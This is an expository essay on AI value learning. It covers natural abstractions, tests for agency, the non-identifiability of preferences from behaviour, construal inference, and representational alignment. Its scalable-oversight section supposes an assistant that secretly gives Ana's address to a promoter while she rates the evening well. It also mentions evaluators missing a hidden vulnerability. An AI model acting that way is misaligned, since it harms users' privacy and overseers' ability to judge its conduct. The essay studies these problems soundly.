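The human scale may not be well separated from neighbouring scales. For example, Ana belongs to a group of friends who make most of their plans together, and some of what she wants on a Friday may be hard to tell apart from what the group wants.

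The theory also provides no method for finding a good condensation. Kirchner scored concepts extracted from small language models. On the openings of children's stories, a tool that looks for rarely active features produced the best scores. The same tool did worse than an older statistical method on a task where the shared fact was which of 50 words had come first. These experiments test a scoring rule. Kirchner had not yet checked whether two sets of concepts with good scores agree with each other, which is the claim that matters most here.

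### Too many natural abstractions

Even if all this mathematics works as its inventors hope, it can yield natural latents at several scales. Two samples of Ana's skin share her genome, two years of her evenings share her tastes, and two cities' price lists share a rate of inflation. The genome, the tastes and the inflation rate are each roughly a natural latent, in descriptions of cells, a person and an economy respectively. Which one a learner finds depends on the parts into which the world is divided. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the learners have already agreed on those parts, so anyone who applies the theorem must first choose a scale.

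Condensation has the same feature. Demski remarks that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame, and prefers to think of the variables as questions that interest us. This is a sensible way to set up the theory, but it means that condensation produces human-scale concepts when we start it with human-scale questions.

In the 2022 AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth recalls starting out by studying the bacterium *E. coli* and financial markets at around the same time. Biologists describe the bacterium as gathering information and making decisions when it swims towards sugar, and people talk about markets as though they had goals too. Wentworth thinks both descriptions capture something real, so natural concepts of agency can be found well below and well above the human scale.

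Steiner raised a version of this objection that applies even among descriptions of people. The hope behind natural abstractions is that "human values" is one of them, so that a machine would already have the concept and its designers would only need to activate it. But people describe one another in many ways, and several of the resulting concepts are called human values. For example, the term could mean what Ana reliably chooses or what she would choose after careful thought. If none of these concepts is natural, the hope fails. If one is, Steiner saw no reason why nearly all of them shouldn't be, and they might even form a continuum. The structure of the world would then provide most of the information needed to pick out the right concept, but not almost all of it. The more similar concepts there are, the more carefully people must choose the examples they use to point to the right one.

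*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, a short reply offered with low confidence, argues that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural the more strongly it is favoured by learning algorithms that can learn our universe efficiently, and the easier it is to locate in efficient models of the world. AI systems should then mostly use the most natural version of a concept. The reply tentatively suggests that for values this would be "the minimal latents of ideal values". Ideal values here are those that a fully informed person would be happy for a powerful system to pursue.

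One reader objected that this seems to concede Steiner's point, since the machine would learn something other than the values people want it to have. The reply was that the minimal version captures what all the models of human values have in common, and that a machine could safely pursue it. The reply gives no argument that this would be safe, and there is reason to doubt it. The models of Ana's health match on her ordinary months but differ on the pump, so a summary of what they share would give the machine no guidance in the cases where it needs it. Degrees of naturalness could in principle also settle the question of scale, but nothing in the definition makes people more natural than cells, which are older, far more numerous and much more uniform.

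Lang, Chan and Jenner classify Steiner's objection as a challenge to one claim on their list, that the set of abstractions is discrete. (Steiner also speculated that real systems may learn too few natural abstractions, which challenges a separate claim.) Their own critique is largely different. They found gaps in the theory, questioned how much it would help with alignment and criticised how the research was done. Wentworth accepted that several key claims lacked theoretical support, including one he had taken from physics, that a quantity determined by many parts must be a small summary of them. The 2025 theorem answers part of this criticism because it has explicit assumptions and error bounds. However, it holds for any choice of parts, so it does not answer Steiner's objection.

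A more radical objection is that learners share concepts only because they resemble each other. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes a six-by-six grid of squares that a program can turn black or white. One program scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making a black centre with a white rim. If both programs have to be short, the first will probably develop concepts of "top half" and "bottom half", and the second of "centre" and "rim". The grid and the limits are the same for both programs, but their different goals lead to different concepts. On this view, a machine would share Ana's concepts only if it shared her senses, her limits and much of what she wants, which is close to von Uexküll's picture of the tick.

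A commenter defended the hypothesis by restricting it to learners with broad abilities. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, but they found both concepts useful as their abilities grew. A narrow program may need only a few of the natural abstractions in its environment, while a very capable one will need nearly all of them, whatever its goals. This is a reasonable answer to the grid example, because the grid is too simple to reward general ability. It helps less with finding the human scale, because a more capable machine is more certain to have good concepts of Ana's cells, of Ana and of the economy she works in, and the designer still has to give it some reason to look for values at the level of Ana herself.

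## Looking for agents of human size

If values belong only to agents, a learner might have reason to look for values in Ana and not in her cells or her economy. A designer could tell it to rank its models by how well they describe some part of the world as an agent with goals, and to read values from the highest-ranked models. But many things besides people can be described well as agents with goals.

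### The wrong thing in the human's place

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) avoids the problem because the designer specifies the human in advance. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines CIRL as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a number θ that only the human knows. At each step, both choose an action and see the other's, so the robot can learn about θ from the human's choices.

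In one of their examples, a person makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. A robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Every paperclip is worth θ and every staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.51, the person's own items are worth slightly more if she makes two paperclips. But a robot that sees this learns only that θ is above one half. If every value of θ was equally likely beforehand, its best estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips and the total reward is 46.9. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that she values the two kinds almost equally, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a person can do better by teaching the robot than by acting as if it weren't there.

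All this works only because the robot knows which events are the person's moves. If a faulty dispenser drops two paperclips on the workbench and the robot counts that as her move, it treats the dispenser's fault as evidence of what she wants. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games and relaxes the assumption that the human is rational. However, the human is still specified as one of the two players from the start.

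Steiner pointed out that, outside the game, the process that produces a learner's data is the whole universe. A learner that can treat only part of the universe as an agent may choose a part larger or smaller than a person.

Suppose Ana gets a flu jab every October. Her immune cells respond to the vaccine by making antibodies, and they would make different ones for a different strain, so one could describe them as trying to keep the virus out. One could also describe her genes as an agent that wants to be copied, since they helped give her a dislike of illness and a love of dancing. Ana herself once lost a month of dancing to the flu and doesn't want to lose another. Her country, acting through its health ministry, wants people to miss fewer days of work, so it pays for the vaccine and sends reminders when too few people turn up.

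Each description helps explain the visit to the clinic, but they would lead an assistant to act differently if the only free appointment that week fell on the night of a dance competition. An assistant that had learned Ana's values might book her in for the following week. One that had learned the ministry's might tell her to take the appointment, in case she forgot to make another. More data wouldn't show that either description is false, because each captures a real pattern. The learner needs a reason to take its values from one description rather than another.

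### Competent preferences

Steiner proposed that the learner choose among such models by looking for "agent-shaped" ones that predict a lot for their size, then read preferences from those. Steiner called the results *competent preferences*.

He didn't give a formula, but one could score a model by comparing its length with the bits it saves in describing the data. The table below uses invented numbers for a learner with records of a whole city, from medical sensors to clinic visits.

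| Agent in the model | Length (bits) | Bits saved | Saved minus length | Saved per bit of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's immune cells | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 3 |
| Ana | 2,000 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 10 |
| The health ministry | 5,000 | 400,000 | 395,000 | 80 |

If the score is the total number of bits saved minus the length of the model, the cells score highest. If it is the number of bits saved per bit of length, the ministry scores highest, because one short model helps to predict a great many people. Ana scores highest only if the learner uses only suitable data, such as a record of where she goes and what she says. Modelling the cells or the ministry would save far fewer bits on that record, but whoever chose it had already picked out Ana.

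Steiner acknowledged that his rule leaves some freedom, such as the choice of programming language or the definition of "agent-shaped", but noted that this freedom is finite. That is reassuring for a world model of many millions of bits, but Ana's model has only 2,000, and changing the language could easily add or remove more than that. In *New year, new research agenda post*, he also worried that rules favouring models with agents in them would lose some useful properties of considering every possible program, and might leave the learner with too little variety.

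He didn't want the rule to select a single model. When he says he likes dancing, he has in mind a model that divides his day into activities, but when he says he likes tasting sugar, he has in mind one made up of brief sensations. He expected a learner to find about ten thousand such models of one person, most of them overlapping. The learner would then have to combine them sensibly, so that it didn't advise him to give up dancing and stay at home eating sugar.

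Steiner didn't want to be modelled in the most detailed way available, because that leads to conclusions such as "the human wants to follow the laws of physics". This is a reason not to settle such conflicts with a single, more detailed model of everything he does. He counted even the decision to learn from humans rather than from evolution as a preference about modelling. A learner can refine such preferences as it learns, but it needs some to start with.

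### Formal tests for agency

Several researchers have tried to define agency precisely enough to test for it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a comparison between two kinds of explanation. A *device* responds to its inputs by fixed rules, perhaps with some randomness. An *agent* chooses actions that serve a goal, with occasional mistakes. Given a record of a system's inputs and outputs, the test computes

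P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the average probability that the agent explanations gave to the system's outputs and M_d is the same average for the device explanations. The averages give more weight to explanations that seemed likelier beforehand.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The device explanations covered about 10^14 sets of rules for reacting to the last move and the square ahead. The agent explanations covered four goals, one for each balloon. The odds were more than 200 million to one that the triangle was a device when it ran in circles, and about 940 to one that it was an agent when it went straight to a balloon. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

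In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation was better if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but the agent explanation was far better if they could switch goals. So the answer depends on which kinds of agent the designer thought to include.

The test is also limited for a learner with unlimited computing power. If the devices include every possible program, some of those programs contain a planner, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. The agent explanation's advantage can never exceed that number, however long the record. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for their running time, but they note that almost everything might then look like an agent, because the agents in their test plan without a penalty for running time. They would compensate by giving complicated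 goals less weight.

The test also assumes that someone has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs. Ana, an immune cell and the health ministry might all pass it.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that something can seem purposeful by luck if we only observe its behaviour. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently, so their test needs experimental results.

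In their simplest example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time, and going left 30%. If an experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left and lets the mouse learn this, the mouse starts going left. It also changes direction if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side. But if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to changes in the ice. The algorithm therefore labels the cheese as the goal and the position as a means to it.

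Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies agents and their goals under certain assumptions. For example, the agents must choose optimally, and the experimenter must be able to change how each part of the world works in ways the agents learn about. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency in AI systems on theirs because their definition describes how a system functions rather than what it experiences.

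Ana passes this test too, because she would stay at home if she learned that the vaccine didn't work. So does the ministry, which would stop sending letters. Evolution may pass as well. Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone made the heater cool the room. They do count a thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently. Similarly, Ana might still like sugar after learning that it harms her, but evolution would have given her a different taste if sugar had always been poisonous. The test can therefore pick out either Ana or something much larger, depending on whether it includes the process that made her.

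The choice of variables also affects how many agents the method finds and what goals it assigns them. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning system in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how much reward they will bring. A detailed diagram shows the system as two agents and a coarser one shows it as a single agent, and they accept both as accurate. When they apply the method to a CIRL game, it wrongly merges the human and the robot into one agent because they share a reward. And if a diagram leaves out what an agent really wants, the method labels whatever leads to it as the goal. A diagram that included flu but not dancing would show Ana as valuing freedom from flu for its own sake.

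MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure degrees of agency. They ask how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision D with n options, made after observing S, their measure is

MEG = max over β of E[ log π_β(D | S) − log(1/n) ].

Here π_β is a model of the system in which the probability of each option is proportional to e^(β × expected utility). β describes how reliably the system pursues the utility, and E is the average over what the system actually does. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two options.

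If nobody knows the goal, an algorithm can search for the utility function that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested both this search and the score for a stated goal in a small grid with a cliff and a gusty wind. Both scores fell as they made the behaviour more random. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the score for the stated goal fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score from the search stayed high, because the best route always led to the nearest goal squares and so fitted a narrower goal. Similarly, if Ana always dances at the same club, the search might identify being at that club as her goal.

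The measure can't choose a level of description either. Any utility function that depends on whether Ana is dancing can also be written in terms of a finer description that records every step, so adding detail to the possible goals never lowers the best score. MacDermott and colleagues point out the extreme case, in which any deterministic system gets the maximum score if its goal can be about its own actions. Scores also add up over decisions, so a ministry that makes a thousand yes-or-no decisions can score up to about 690, while a person who makes one can score at most about 0.69. The measure can compare the evidence for different goals only after someone has chosen which decisions to include and which variables the goals may concern.

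It also gives the same score to a mouse that always finds the cheese and one that always avoids it, because each mouse's behavior is equally predictable from its goal, whether that is to get the cheese or to avoid it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to anything that does worse than chance, but for a person whose goals are unknown, this would require an assumption about whether she usually achieves them.

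### Preferences that behaviour cannot reveal

Even if a learner settles on Ana as the agent and has terms for dancing, buses and flu jabs, it may still misjudge what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an explanation of someone's behaviour into two parts. The *reward function* R gives the value of each action in each situation. The *planner* p turns those values into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour π if p(R) = π.

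Many very different pairs explain the same behaviour. The table applies their examples to Ana.

| What Ana wants | How she chooses | Length of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dancing, friends, health and so on | Fairly sensibly, with human biases | Probably well above the minimum |
| The exact opposite | As above, but treating bad as good and good as bad | About the same as the row above |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed rules that ignore what she wants | Close to the minimum |
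| To do whatever she in fact does | By taking the best immediate action | Close to the minimum |
| To avoid whatever she in fact does | By taking the worst immediate action | Close to the minimum |

The last three rows are so short because they can be built from the shortest pair that explains Ana's behaviour. Applying that pair's planner to its reward function gives a complete description of what she does, and a few more instructions turn this description into any of the three rows. Each row is therefore at most a small, fixed number of bits longer than the shortest explanation. Reversing both the rewards and the planner also takes only a few instructions, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish Ana's values from their opposite.

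This argument assumes a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation is probably longer than those in the last three rows, because it has to specify how strong each bias is, but they don't prove it. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

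Watching Ana for longer wouldn't help, because the argument starts from a learner that can already predict what she would do in every situation. The earlier estimate that "Ana likes dancing" saves half a bit every Friday relied on assuming that people tend to do what they like. The description "Ana hates dancing and tends to do what she hates" would save exactly as much.

Competent preferences avoid part of this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only pairs that reproduce behaviour exactly, so "Ana wants to do whatever she does" must include a full list of what she does. A short model in which Ana likes dancing and usually acts on that preference may predict far more for its size. The rule could also exclude a planner that seeks the worst outcome from counting as an agent. But that exclusion is an assumption about how people choose, and nothing in Ana's behaviour supports it. Armstrong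 and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* and argue that any method of learning preferences needs some.

### Clear values or realistic people

The simplest assumption is that people are perfectly rational, which makes their values easy to infer, but the inferred values are absurd. Steiner observed that a learner that assumed this would have to conclude that people who buy lottery tickets or don't wear seat belts see some value in doing so, and that it should preserve that value into the far future. Similarly, a learner that assumed people can't be manipulated would infer that they love deception if they gave it high ratings after being deceived.

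A more realistic psychology avoids these conclusions but leaves more doubt about values. Suppose Ana pays £2 a week for a lottery ticket that wins £1 on average. If she judges her chances correctly and values the possible winnings at their average, she must get at least £1 worth of enjoyment from the ticket. If she thinks she is twice as likely to win as she really is, she may get no enjoyment from it. Many combinations of overestimated chances and enjoyment between these two cases fit her purchases equally well.

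One commenter asked Steiner what made driving without a seat belt irrational. He replied that it is irrational only within a description of people that includes wants and choices. A description of someone's atoms contains no conflict between what she does and what she values. To recognise a mistake, a learner therefore needs both a human-scale model and an assumption about which kinds of mistake people make.

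Steiner thought it was worth trying dropout and similar techniques on models of people to see whether they could supply what is missing. But he expected a training penalty favouring the human way of describing people to be much more complicated than the usual penalties. A machine might have to learn the penalty too, and would need some basis for doing so. He increasingly suspected that any model flexible enough to learn human values would also be flexible enough to predict people in some inhuman way.

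Yet people judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. This supports Steiner's conclusion that a machine's model of people needs information from humans about humans. People's answers are an imperfect guide, since cultures differ on what is rational and people may assess their own values differently when the questions come in another order. But Ana and her friends can tell a machine that she goes dancing because she enjoys it and misses the bus because she is disorganised, which it can't learn from her movements.

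## Learning human concepts from human data

If a machine's model of people has to draw on information from them, someone has to decide how to collect and use that information. One way to collect it is to ask people. Their actions also show how they picture a situation, as long as the machine allows that their picture may differ from its own.

### Inferring how someone pictures a task

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a weakness of *inverse reinforcement learning*, the family of methods that infer a reward from behaviour. These methods usually assume that people plan with an accurate model of the world, so whatever happens to someone looks like something she wanted. In the paper's example, a person standing in a bike lane would seem to want a bicycle to hit her, though she may not know that the lane is there.

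People in fact simplify most tasks, because attention is limited. Rane and colleagues call a simplified picture of a task a *construal*. Let T be the true rules by which actions change the situation, and T̃ the rules that the person has in mind when she plans. From a record ζ of what she did, their method infers her reward R and her construal T̃ together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(ζ).

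P(ζ | R, T̃) is the product of the probabilities that a mostly rational planner who wanted R and believed T̃ would choose each action in the record. The standard method replaces T̃ with the true rules T and infers only R.

Rane and colleagues imagine Alice, who wants coffee and much prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant. Sometimes she can reach the bakery only by cutting through unlocked buildings, and she may not know they are unlocked. Suppose we watch her in three neighbourhoods. In the first, the bakery is on the street, and she goes there. In the other two, it is in a courtyard behind unlocked buildings, and she goes to the fast-food restaurant. We assume that she picks her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both, and that the four explanations in the table are equally likely at the start.

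| What Alice prefers | Knows the buildings are unlocked | Probability of her three trips | Probability of the explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 1% |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 7% |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 | 83% |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 | 9% |

The standard method uses only the first two rows and wrongly infers, with 90% confidence, that Alice prefers fast food. The joint method gives the bakery a probability of about 83% and also infers that she probably doesn't know about the buildings.

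But the joint method depends on its starting assumptions. If the observer had started with only a 5% chance that Alice didn't know, it would still have favoured fast food, with a probability of about 60%. The observer therefore needs a reasonably accurate estimate of how often people overlook such things.

Rane and colleagues tested the method on mazes with the same structure. Each contained square blocks, some with pale notches that a person could walk through. Simulated walkers either used the notches or treated every block as solid. When the notches were the only way to reach a walker's favourite goal in two out of three mazes, the standard method confidently chose the wrong goal, while the joint method chose the right one. The two methods did about equally well in the other scenarios.

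The researchers also showed the routes to 100 people and asked them what each walker preferred. In the hard scenario 70% were right, and in the others at least 98% were. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, but both figures come from only four scenarios, so the comparison is weak evidence. The hard scenario is more informative, because most people got it right, which shows that people consider what a stranger may have failed to notice.

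How bad can the mistake get? Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on the difference between the rewards that the two methods would earn on the true task:

γ R_max / (1 − γ)² × (largest mismatch between T and T̃).

R_max is the largest reward available in one step, and γ makes later rewards count for less, as in the Bellman update. The mismatch is the sum of the differences between the probabilities that T and T̃ give to each possible next state. If γ is 0.9 and R_max is 1, a mismatch of 0.1 allows a difference of up to 9, when the maximum total reward is 10. This doesn't rule out small misunderstandings doing that much damage, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

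The main limitation for the question of scale is that the researchers wrote both construals into the program. The observer already had a term for the notches, and the walker's model was the observer's model with one detail removed. Joint inference can choose among human-scale models, but a learner whose native ontology contains only particles would first need another way to generate candidate models that contain streets and bakeries.

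Joint inference also can't resolve cases like Ana's lottery tickets, where different combinations of beliefs and wants explain the same behaviour equally well. The learner will need to ask her which combination is right.

### Feedback based on a mistaken belief

Asking people has its own problem, because their answers also depend on what they have noticed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies a person who rates an AI's behaviour without fully understanding what the AI did. In one example, the evaluator hasn't spotted a security vulnerability in the code.

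In their model, a person evaluates behaviour through a set of features that make up her ontology. The true value to her of some course of behaviour ξ is a weighted sum,

G(ξ) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(ξ),

where fᵢ(ξ) is the amount of feature i that the behaviour really has and wᵢ is how much she cares about it. But she can rate only what she believes happened. If bᵢ(ξ) is the amount of feature i that she believes is there, her rating reflects

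Σ wᵢ bᵢ(ξ).

A learner given both the facts and a person's beliefs can infer the weights from her ratings and then apply those weights to the facts.

Suppose an assistant organises Ana's evenings. Dancing is worth 3 to her, and having her address passed to a stranger is worth −10. She rates one evening 3, because she danced and doesn't know that the assistant gave her address to the club's promoter. A learner that assumes she knows everything will infer that she doesn't mind. The next week the same thing happens, but she finds out and rates the evening −7. A learner that tracks what she believed can subtract 3 for the dancing and get −10 for the address. It can also lower the first evening's value to −7, although she rated it 3.

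If Ana never found out about any such case, her ratings would fit every possible weight on her privacy. In general, two sets of weights fit all her ratings equally well if the differences dᵢ between them satisfy

Σ dᵢ bᵢ(ξ) = 0 for every ξ.

This ambiguity does no harm if the same differences also satisfy

Σ dᵢ fᵢ(ξ) = 0 for every ξ,

because then both sets of weights give the same true values. Lang and Forré call a model of the person's beliefs *complete* when the first condition always implies the second. In that case, ratings of enough different behaviour determine what all of it is worth to her. This partly answers Wentworth's worry about a genocide that never shows up in the pictures. The person need not notice every genocide, but some of the behaviour she rates has to be such that she would believe that one had taken place.

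The AI has to represent both what it did and what the evaluator thinks it did in terms of her features, which nobody can list. Lang and Forré therefore look for a weaker requirement. The AI can use a larger set of its own features, provided that each of the evaluator's features is a weighted sum of the AI's. The same weighted sums must also turn the AI's representation of her beliefs into her beliefs. They say that such a model *covers* hers. If the covering model is also complete, the learner can fit weights directly to its own features without finding out which features she uses.

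This is a more modest goal than making the AI think in human-scale terms, but it still rules out some ontologies. Particle positions alone won't do, for example, because whether Ana is dancing is not a weighted sum of the positions of her particles. Giving the AI a separate feature for every possible state of the world would solve this problem, since any concept would be the sum of the features for the states it includes. But a rating of one state would then reveal nothing about any other, so the model would be complete only if people's ratings covered every state. The features therefore have to be able to express people's concepts as weighted sums, and there have to be few enough of them for people's ratings to determine the weights.

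Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from inside a large pretrained model, after adapting it to imitate the evaluator's beliefs. They present the proposal as preliminary, and it rests on assumptions they have not tested. One is that the concepts people use are weighted sums of the model's features.

### Teaching a machine which things are alike

After learning what Ana thinks of some evenings, a learner still has to predict what she will think of others. Most learning methods do this by comparing each new case with similar old ones, so it matters whether the machine's measure of similarity matches people's. *Representational alignment* is the degree to which two systems treat the same things as similar or different.

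Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether this kind of alignment makes values easier to learn. They start with a simple case in which someone has rated two actions, y₁ and y₂, and the learner must predict her rating of a third. If the new action has similarity c to each of the others, and they have similarity d to each other, the prediction is

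c (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + d).

Suppose Ana has told her household robot off for reading her diary and for opening her letters. Each act counts as −30, and the two have a similarity of 0.5. The robot is now considering whether to listen to her voicemail. A person would consider this much the same sort of thing, with a similarity of perhaps 0.6 to each earlier act, and the formula would then predict −24. A robot that judges similarity by comparing the movements of its own arm might put it at 0.1. It would then predict −4 and might well listen to the voicemail.

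In their main experiment, Wynn and colleagues collected 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100, and how similar the actions were to one another. A simple learning program then received a fixed table of similarities between the actions, taken from one of several language models. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose one of ten actions and received that action's moral rating. These actions all came from the same set of 25. Afterwards, the program had to choose among the other 25 without feedback.

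Programs whose tables were more like the human one earned higher ratings and chose fewer immoral actions, both while learning and on the new actions. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten sets of ratings, including honesty and fairness, and mostly found the same. When the ratings were of how difficult each action was, a more human-like table didn't significantly help with new actions. They suspect this is because difficulty varies so much from person to person. They also ran a control in which the reward was the number of letters in the description. A human-like table wasn't the best for that, as one would expect if it helps with values because values follow the distinctions people draw.

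The researchers also ran over 2,300 simulations with artificial data, in which alignment correlated with average reward at between 0.65 and 0.75. These are less convincing because the researchers calculated the similarity table from the moral scores, so a perfectly aligned program in effect started with information about which actions would have similar scores. But the simulations do show that a bad table can be worse than none, since below a certain degree of alignment, the program did worse than one that treated all the actions as unrelated.

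The effect was much weaker when nine chatbots played the game in words. The correlation between alignment and reward was only 0.1, apparently because most of the chatbots chose almost no immoral actions, which left little room for improvement. All the human ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States. The actions were already sentences about people doing things, so none of these programs could have represented them at the level of molecules.

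Vision models start from pixels, which makes them a better test. Such a model turns each image into a point in a space with many dimensions and places similar things, such as two sheep, close together (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) found that these spaces match human judgement better for closely related things, such as breeds of dog, than for broad categories. People group dogs and fish together as animals, even though they look different. One widely used model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background.

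To correct this, the researchers used a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. The pictures might show Ana dancing salsa under red lights, a stranger dancing tango under blue lights, and Ana sitting under red lights. Someone thinking about activities would pick the third picture, while a model that relies on colour would pick the second.

They began with an existing collection of people's odd-one-out choices and adjusted a large vision model to imitate them. The adjusted model agreed with people 61.7% of the time. The highest rate possible was about 66.7%, because people disagree with each other. They then used this model as a teacher. It sorted a large collection of photographs into clusters and made odd-one-out choices for as many new sets of three as they needed. Finally, they trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's choices and its confidence in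 each.

The researchers collected three kinds of new human judgements to test whether this worked at different levels. Random guessing would match a third of them.

| Kind of judgement | Models before training | Models after training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At the boundary of a category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

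The models could beat the human figure because the correct answer was the one most people gave, and individuals often disagree with the majority. Training also made the models' uncertainty match people's more closely. Its correlation with how long people took over the broad comparisons rose from little or none to about 0.5. Two multimodal language models from Google's Gemini family, which did not have this training, did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision models had before it.

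So training can move a model's level of description towards the human one, and the gain was largest for the most abstract judgements. The training also made the models more useful. They improved in 32 of 40 tests of learning categories from a single labelled picture of each, and their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that tend to fool vision models. But the tests used categories that people had chosen, such as pets, birds and flowers, so the results don't show that human concepts are better in general. There is no obvious reason the training would help a model predict the next video frame.

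Some of the human structure came from the researchers' procedure as well as from people's answers. They chose the pictures using the teacher's clusters, so each set of three tended to contain two that were closely related and one that wasn't, and the examples already reflected a hierarchy of categories. The human data are also limited to still pictures, mostly of objects. A model could learn from them that salsa and tango belong together, but not that Ana is out dancing because her friend has had bad news. Even a model that has learned the human structure could lose it if its designers went back to training it for prediction alone.

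### Words as a guide to scale

Few people have time to compare thousands of sets of pictures, but people have already written a great deal about which distinctions matter to them. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024) introduced a way for a robot to use this knowledge. The robot learns a task from demonstrations without knowing the reward, so it can't easily tell which details of a scene the demonstrator was responding to.

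*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), which builds on the method, writes its central step as

ŝ = f(s, ℓ),

where s is what the robot perceives, ℓ is an instruction in ordinary language and ŝ is a simplified state. First, a captioning program turns the scene into a list of features in words. A language model then uses the instruction to work out which of them are relevant to the task, and the robot learns to act on the simplified state. Because the language model knows how people use words, a robot that has learned to pick up a cup should also be able to pick up "something to drink with".

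The information bottleneck requires a measurable target to define what is relevant. Here a sentence defines it instead, and the level of description can change with each request. An instruction about a coral reef could produce different features from one about a single fish. But the language model can select only from what the captioning program describes. If Ana wants her grandmother's cup and the program describes it only as a "cup", no number of demonstrations will teach the robot that it matters which cup it brings.

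On one speculative account, which draws on neuroscience and machine learning, most human values are linguistic concepts. People learn concepts such as fairness and loyalty from their culture by predicting what they will hear and read, roughly as a language model learns the meanings of words. Another system in the brain then learns to attach good or bad feelings to those concepts. Basic drives such as hunger have a separate origin and often conflict with professed values. If this is right, an AI trained on human writing should form much the same value concepts as people do, and those concepts should become more accurate as the AI improves. It would be harder to make the AI act on them and to stop anyone, including the AI itself, from exploiting flaws in them.

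The account fits loyalty better than dancing, because Ana may well have enjoyed moving to music before she could talk. The account also implies that learned values will be easy to distort. If two ideas often appear together, they move closer in the learner's space of concepts, and approval of one spreads to the other. This is how the account explains propaganda. A machine that had read thousands of advertisements promoting dance classes for weight loss might come to treat Ana's love of salsa as a wish to lose weight.

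Languages also differ in the concepts they contain. Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, gives the example of the Korean word *jeong*, a kind of affection between liking and loving that is never romantic and takes time to grow. She argues that nobody can fully understand it without learning a lot about Korean culture. People and machines have even less in common than speakers of different languages, so she expects their vocabularies to overlap only partly.

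In 2019, Steiner considered an AI that learns from both sensory data and human-written text. He thought that, with plentiful resources, it would not learn a single model that connects words to the world in a way that lets its designers call up a concept by typing its name. The pressure to predict would push the AI to a lower level of description, and it would then no longer extend words to new cases as people do. He added that if designers knew how to prevent this in a model that uses words, they could probably use the same knowledge to teach the concepts directly.

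The earlier calculation changes when the data includes text, because human concepts are then part of the data and not just one way of summarising it. A particle model needs five million bits to specify a procedure for recognising dancing, and the procedure could never save that many bits on footage of Ana's Fridays. But a learner that also has to predict text can save bits every time a person writes the word "dancing". If the procedure saves five bits each time, it makes up for its length after a million uses, and the web contains far more than that.

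This doesn't help with a learner that has unlimited computing power, because it can predict the word "dancing" from the particles in a writer's brain and fingers. Steiner is right about that extreme case. For a learner that can't simulate writers, the concepts behind their words are among the best shortcuts, and a better learner may just get better at using them. Steiner allowed that the trick might work in practice.

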